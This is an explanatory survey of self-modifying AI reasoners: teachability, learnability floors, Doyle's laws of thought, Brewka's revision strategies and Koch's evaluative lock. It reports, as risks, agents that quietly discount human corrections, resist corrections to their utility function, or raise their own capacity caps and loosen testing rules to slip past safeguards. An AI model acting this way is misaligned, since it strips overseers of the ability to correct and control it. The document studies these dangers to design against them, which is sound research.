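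In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new human information, such as corrections and revised goals, after any series of self-modifications it is allowed to make. An agent could lose this ability while performing as well as before. For example, an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections could keep learning while gradually giving the corrections less weight.

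They propose adding a "learnability floor" to the Two-Gate rule. Before accepting a change, the designers would give the new version a fixed set of corrections, measure how much it improves on related cases, and reject the change if it improves too little. For example, the clinic could give each new version ten corrected tuberculosis diagnoses and then test it on ten other tuberculosis patients.

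The experimental evidence for the underlying problem is weak. In what they describe as a toy example, Wang and colleagues trained a model on an artificial classification task, stopping at a set limit in one condition and continuing well beyond it in the other. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When they gave both models the same corrections, accuracy on new correction cases rose by 0.50 points in the first condition and 0.44 points in the second, a small difference compared with the reported spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points in each condition. Neither model modified itself, so the experiment shows at most that longer training can slightly reduce the effect of corrections.

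They also answer several objections. One is that an agent that keeps receiving updates must remain correctable. They reply that an update can run without changing anything important, as in their example of the shrinking weight. Another is that preserving the ability to learn will reduce performance. They accept this, and recommend reserving a limited amount of capacity for future corrections in high-stakes systems.

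The realistic agent rejects harmful modifications because it judges them by its current utility function, but this also makes it hard to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers tried to correct a mistake in that function, the agent would judge the correction in the same way and resist it. It might also remove its own ability to explore or to learn new values if that ability lowered its expected utility. A designer who is unsure of the utility function therefore has a reason not to want the agent to preserve its goals perfectly.

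The Two-Gate rule and the learnability floor work only if the agent can't weaken them. If the clinic program could raise its own capacity cap from 6 to 6,000, its next change could pass the test without breaking the rules, and the original guarantee would no longer apply.

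## Whether some part of the reasoner must stay fixed

Some cases suggest that part of a self-modifying reasoner must stay fixed. A capacity cap preserves a program's ability to learn only while the program can't raise the cap, and Lenat had to move part of Eurisko into protected code to stop its heuristics from tampering with their own records. There are good arguments that something must stay fixed whenever the reasoner judges a change, but it is much harder to show that one particular part must never change.

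### Laws of thought

Doyle (1989), in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, calls the restrictions on an agent's possible mental states its constitution. A state is a set of beliefs, desires and intentions. The fixed part of the constitution is the constitutive logic, which requires each state to be consistent and closed (containing everything the logic derives from it). The variable part consists of laws of thought, rules about the agent's own mental states that it may adopt or abandon. The agent automatically follows any law it currently holds. If the constitution forbids a combination of beliefs, the agent can't hold it however long it thinks.

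A state is legal if it is consistent, closed and satisfies every law of thought it contains. One kind of law is a default rule, which requires the agent to believe c whenever its state contains everything in A and nothing in B. The states that satisfy this rule are

$$\{\,S : \text{if } A\subseteq S \text{ and } B\cap S=\varnothing, \text{ then } c\in S\,\}$$

Suppose the clinic program can hold only four items: F (the patient has a fever), I (the patient has influenza), N (the patient does not have influenza) and R, a default rule that requires I whenever the state contains F but not N. The constitutive logic forbids I and N together and derives nothing else.

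| State | Legal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F, R | No | The rule requires I |
| F, I, R | Yes | The program has followed the rule |
| F, N, R | Yes | N blocks the rule |
| F, I, N, R | No | I and N contradict each other |
| F | Yes | The state contains no rule to satisfy |

Of the 16 possible sets, 11 are legal. If the program is in the state F, I, R and accepts a laboratory result that adds N, it has to drop I. If the laboratory then withdraws the result, removing only N would leave the illegal set F, R, so the program normally restores I too. Its constitution requires this extra change even though nobody asked the program to reconsider influenza.

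When the outbreak ends, the program can drop R and stop inferring influenza from fever. Laws of thought can also apply to any subject. For example, one could require the program to believe a report unless it has evidence that the source is unreliable. Amending that law would change how the program reasons about everything it reads.

The program can choose its laws, but the fixed part of the constitution determines what they mean by specifying which states satisfy each one. Designers have some choice about what to include in the fixed part. Doyle notes that they can move a law that bans a combination of beliefs into the logic. Defaults have to remain laws, because a new premise never removes a conclusion in an ordinary logic, whereas the laboratory result removed the conclusion I.

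### Why a reasoner might tie its own hands

Doyle argues that restrictions like these need not make an agent less rational, even though they take away options. An option can look good now and turn out badly later, and working out the later consequences every time takes a lot of effort. His example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would draw him to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast so he could listen but not steer towards them.

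Suppose the clinic program checks for drug allergies before recommending a treatment, and the check takes as long as trying two rules. For any one patient, trying two more rules may look more useful, because allergic reactions are rare. Only years of records show the value of the check, and the program can't search them in one second. A law of thought that requires the check gives the program the benefit of those records without having to search them. People do something similar when they act on a lesson without recalling how they learned it.

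Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, explains how an agent could decide whether a default is worth having. Each morning he assumes that his car works. If he is right, this costs him only the effort c of packing and starting the car. If he is wrong, he wastes that effort and then has to do a full check, which costs C. Checking first costs C every day. If p is the probability that the car works, the assumption is better when

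$$pC > c$$

If packing takes 2 minutes and a full check takes 60, he should assume that the car works unless the probability that it does is below one in 30. He can do this calculation once and keep the result as a habit. The designers of most AI systems at the time did such calculations themselves, but Doyle argues that an agent could do them. The probability and the costs can change after the designers have finished, which is a good reason to let an agent amend its laws.

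An agent must represent its laws to amend them. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) had already described a program that represents aspects of itself in a single language, so that it can reason about them all in the same terms.

The Ulysses example doesn't fit amendable laws well, however. The ropes worked because Ulysses couldn't untie them, whereas a law that the agent can drop at any time gives no protection against temptation. A law about states also can't protect itself by requiring its own presence, because a state has to satisfy only the laws it contains, and a state without that law wouldn't violate it.

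Doyle also allows a constitution to restrict changes from one state to another, which could solve this problem. For example, the constitution could let the clinic program amend the allergy law only overnight, when no patient is waiting and the program has time to consult the records.

### Revising the strategy for revising beliefs

When new information conflicts with old, a reasoner needs a strategy for deciding what to give up. Many formal theories keep this strategy separate from the reasoner's beliefs. In *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies*, Brewka includes it among those beliefs, so the reasoner can revise it like any other.

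Every statement in the knowledge base has a name, so other statements can refer to it. The statement "d₁ < d₂" means that d₁ is more reliable than d₂, and that the agent should give up d₂ if they conflict. The agent first finds every largest consistent set of its statements. It then keeps the conclusions that all these sets share, uses any reliability information in them to eliminate some of the sets, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

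In one example, Peter tells the agent at 10 o'clock that something is true, and John tells it at 11 o'clock that the same thing is false. The agent prefers newer information to older and reliable sources to unreliable ones. It believes that Peter is more reliable than John, and that reliability matters more than recency. The two preferences conflict over whose report to trust, and at first there are 14 largest consistent sets. All of them contain the statement that reliability matters more, and applying it leaves two sets, one with Peter's report and one with John's. Both imply that Peter's report is more reliable, so the agent eliminates the set with John's and believes Peter.

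Suppose the agent later learns that recency should matter more in a fast-moving epidemic. It can add a statement that reverses the order of its two preferences, and another that the new order is more reliable than the old one. It will then believe John, using the same procedure as before. The agent has changed how it resolves conflicts on any subject, although it has only added statements to its knowledge base. It doesn't have to accept every proposed change, because a new statement has to compete with the old ones.

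Brewka also removes the unrevisable facts that an earlier system of this kind had. The agent then needs extra statements to mark its most reliable information, and Brewka accepts that a set of fixed facts might be more practical.

Some parts still stay fixed, including the logic, the requirement that "more reliable than" be a consistent ordering, and the procedure for drawing conclusions. Suppose two statements each imply that the other is more reliable. Accepting either is then a reason to prefer the other. Using the fixed procedure, the agent concludes only that one of the two is right. Brewka proves that an agent using this procedure always reaches consistent conclusions, whatever strategies it adopts.

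The procedure is too slow for many bounded reasoners. If an agent has 20 independent pairs of conflicting reports and doesn't know which reports are more reliable, there are more than a million largest consistent sets. The knowledge base also grows with every revision. Brewka recognises that an agent with limited resources would have to forget some statements, but leaves how to choose them for later work.

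### The inviolate level

Douglas Hofstadter argues that the machinery running a reasoner's rules stays fixed. In passages collected in Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes*, he accepts that people change their mental rules, the rules that change those rules, and so on, but says their neurons run in the same simple way throughout. Similarly, a Lisp program that edits itself appears to be self-modifying, but the interpreter that runs it treats it as data and doesn't change.

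There is good reason to expect a reasoner to have a fixed level. If it could apply a rule only when another rule allowed its use, it would need a third rule to allow the use of the second, and so on, and it would never reach a conclusion. Hofstadter answers that the lowest-level rules are part of the hardware and run without needing another rule to allow it.

Wang and colleagues cite this inviolate level when they discuss the fixed core of NARS, but it doesn't justify putting the inference rules in that core. In Hofstadter's example, people change their rules of thought while their neurons work as before. Likewise, a general-purpose processor can run NARS with its present induction formula or a different one. The processor limits the program's speed and memory, but it allows changes to more than domain knowledge. Wang and colleagues need their separate argument from limited resources to justify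 fixed inference rules.

Even a reasoner's hardware may change. Learning alters the connections between neurons, and a robot could replace its own processor. The laws of physics would stay fixed, but they apply to every reasoner, so they don't indicate which parts of a particular reasoner to protect.

### Stable during each judgement

Koch argues that a reasoner needs a stable standard while it judges a change. If the clinic program scored one version of itself by its correct diagnoses and another by its missed pneumonias, it couldn't tell which was better. He calls this requirement "local evaluative closure". It is local because a standard that is stable during one judgement may itself become the target of a later change. In symbols, with N for a standard and t for an episode of judgement,

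$$\forall t\,\exists N\;(N \text{ is fixed during } t)\quad\not\Rightarrow\quad \exists N\,\forall t\;(N \text{ is fixed during } t)$$

In a relay race, too, someone is carrying the baton at every stage, but nobody carries it the whole way.

The clinic program could use a different fixed standard each month. In January, it could test new rules by their share of correct diagnoses. In February, it could use doctors' ratings of past cases to decide whether that share is a good measure. In March, it could use patients' recovery to test the doctors' ratings.

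### Which standard approves a new one?

Suppose the clinic program considers replacing its evaluation criterion, the share of correct diagnoses, with the one that counts a missed pneumonia as ten false alarms. Under the new criterion, it would choose Version B, which misses fewer pneumonias, over Version A, which gets more diagnoses right. That choice is worse by the old criterion and better by the new one, so the program would reject the change if it judged by the old criterion. A program that started with the new criterion would reject the old one for the same reason.

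Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock. If the reasoner must judge a new criterion by the old one, it can adopt only criteria that serve the old one, such as a quicker test that usually picks the same version. The Gödel machine has this limit. But if the reasoner can judge a new criterion by its own standard, the test is worthless, because a criterion that gave full marks to any program that adopted it would pass.

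The clinic could instead judge each criterion by how likely patients are to be alive a year later under the versions it selects. By that standard, the old criterion could be mistaken, because it treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. One-year survival is then the deeper criterion, and the same problem returns if someone proposes to change it.

A reasoner can also find fault with a criterion without appealing to a deeper standard. The criterion might rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which makes it useless for choosing among them. It might also conflict with the reasoner's judgements about particular cases, which shows that the criterion or the judgements must change, but not which. Doyle compares legal states to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and attitudes agree. But agreement doesn't show that the principles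 are right, since a cruel person's principles and attitudes may agree perfectly.

An agent that chooses its beliefs by expected utility might accept false ones for a large enough reward. Doyle says that probability alone is a bad guide to what to assume, because "this patient has influenza or does not" is certain but worthless. He calls choosing by utility alone wishful thinking. Expected utility combines the two, but it doesn't rule out self-deception. In Pascal's wager, which Doyle uses as an example, belief in God has an infinite expected reward as long as God's existence is possible, so the strength of the evidence makes no difference. The agent would need a separate requirement that its beliefs be accurate.

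People sometimes change their criteria without being able to evaluate the new ones in advance. Koch discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's preferences in ways that are hard to predict. The person's later approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because the experience also produced the preferences behind the approval. Unlike a person, a program can try a new criterion on a copy of itself and study the results instead of guessing them, but it still has to judge those results by some criterion.

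### Is it the same reasoner afterwards?

If a program changes a few rules but keeps its control strategy and evaluation criterion, those stable parts are a reason to call it the same reasoner. Koch points out that this reason no longer applies if every part can change. He asks what successive versions must share to count as one system, but leaves the question open.

One possible answer is that a reasoner stays the same if it changes gradually. If the clinic program replaced one of its 40 original rules each night, each version would share 39 rules with the one before, but after 40 nights none of the original rules would be left. Descent from the original isn't enough for strict identity either. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has many descendants, and they can't all be identical to it while differing from one another.

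For a bounded reasoner, whether its self-knowledge still applies may matter more than whether some part of it stays fixed. If a medical program got seven out of ten diagnoses right and then changed its diagnostic rules, that record may be poor evidence of how far to trust it now, even if it keeps the same name and memory. If it changed only its criterion for scoring diagnoses, the log still shows what it diagnosed and what happened to the patients, but the old scores may be misleading. The program should therefore store outcomes as well as scores, so that it can rescore past diagnoses under the new criterion.

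### A protected core

The best reason to protect a core is that some mistakes destroy the means of correcting them. If a program adopted a revision rule that ignored unfavourable evidence, for example, it couldn't use that evidence to correct the rule. The protected parts only have to be better than what the program, with its limited time and evidence, would probably replace them with. Some guarantees also depend on a fixed part. Brewka's agent keeps its conclusions consistent only because it can't rewrite the procedure that produces them.

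If the core is fixed, the program can't repair a mistake in it. Its designers are bounded reasoners too and may have made mistakes, and because of Löb's theorem, the program can't give a general proof that the theory it reasons with is sound. Someone outside the program has to notice a mistake in the core and fix it. A clinic with a good technician may find this acceptable, but it should still keep the core small, because each added part could contain a mistake that the program can't repair.

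### An amendable core

The best argument for an amendable core is that the designers will probably get something wrong, and nobody outside the reasoner may be available to correct it. A core that is merely hard to change can provide much of the protection of a fixed one. Doyle lets an agent change any of its beliefs, desires or intentions, but allows some to be harder to change than others. The clinic program could require any change to its revision rule to pass a test on a copy in three successive months, with the old rule judging the results. It could also keep the old version for a year in case it had to go back.

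The drawback is that no protection is permanent. The program could first reduce the required tests from three months to one, and then adopt a change that would have failed in the second month. The clinic could make the testing requirement itself harder to amend, but then it would have to decide how hard that restriction should be to amend. At some point the clinic has to make a requirement unchangeable or accept that the program might remove it.

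Small risks also add up. If each amendment has an independent 1% chance of disabling the program's ability to correct itself, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 amendments will do so. Suppose a protected core has a 20% chance of containing an equally serious flaw, which the program could fix if the core were amendable. The amendable core is then safer for up to 22 amendments, and the protected core is safer beyond that. A reasoner that can amend its core should therefore do so rarely, and a clinic whose technician can repair the core has less reason to let the program amend it at all.
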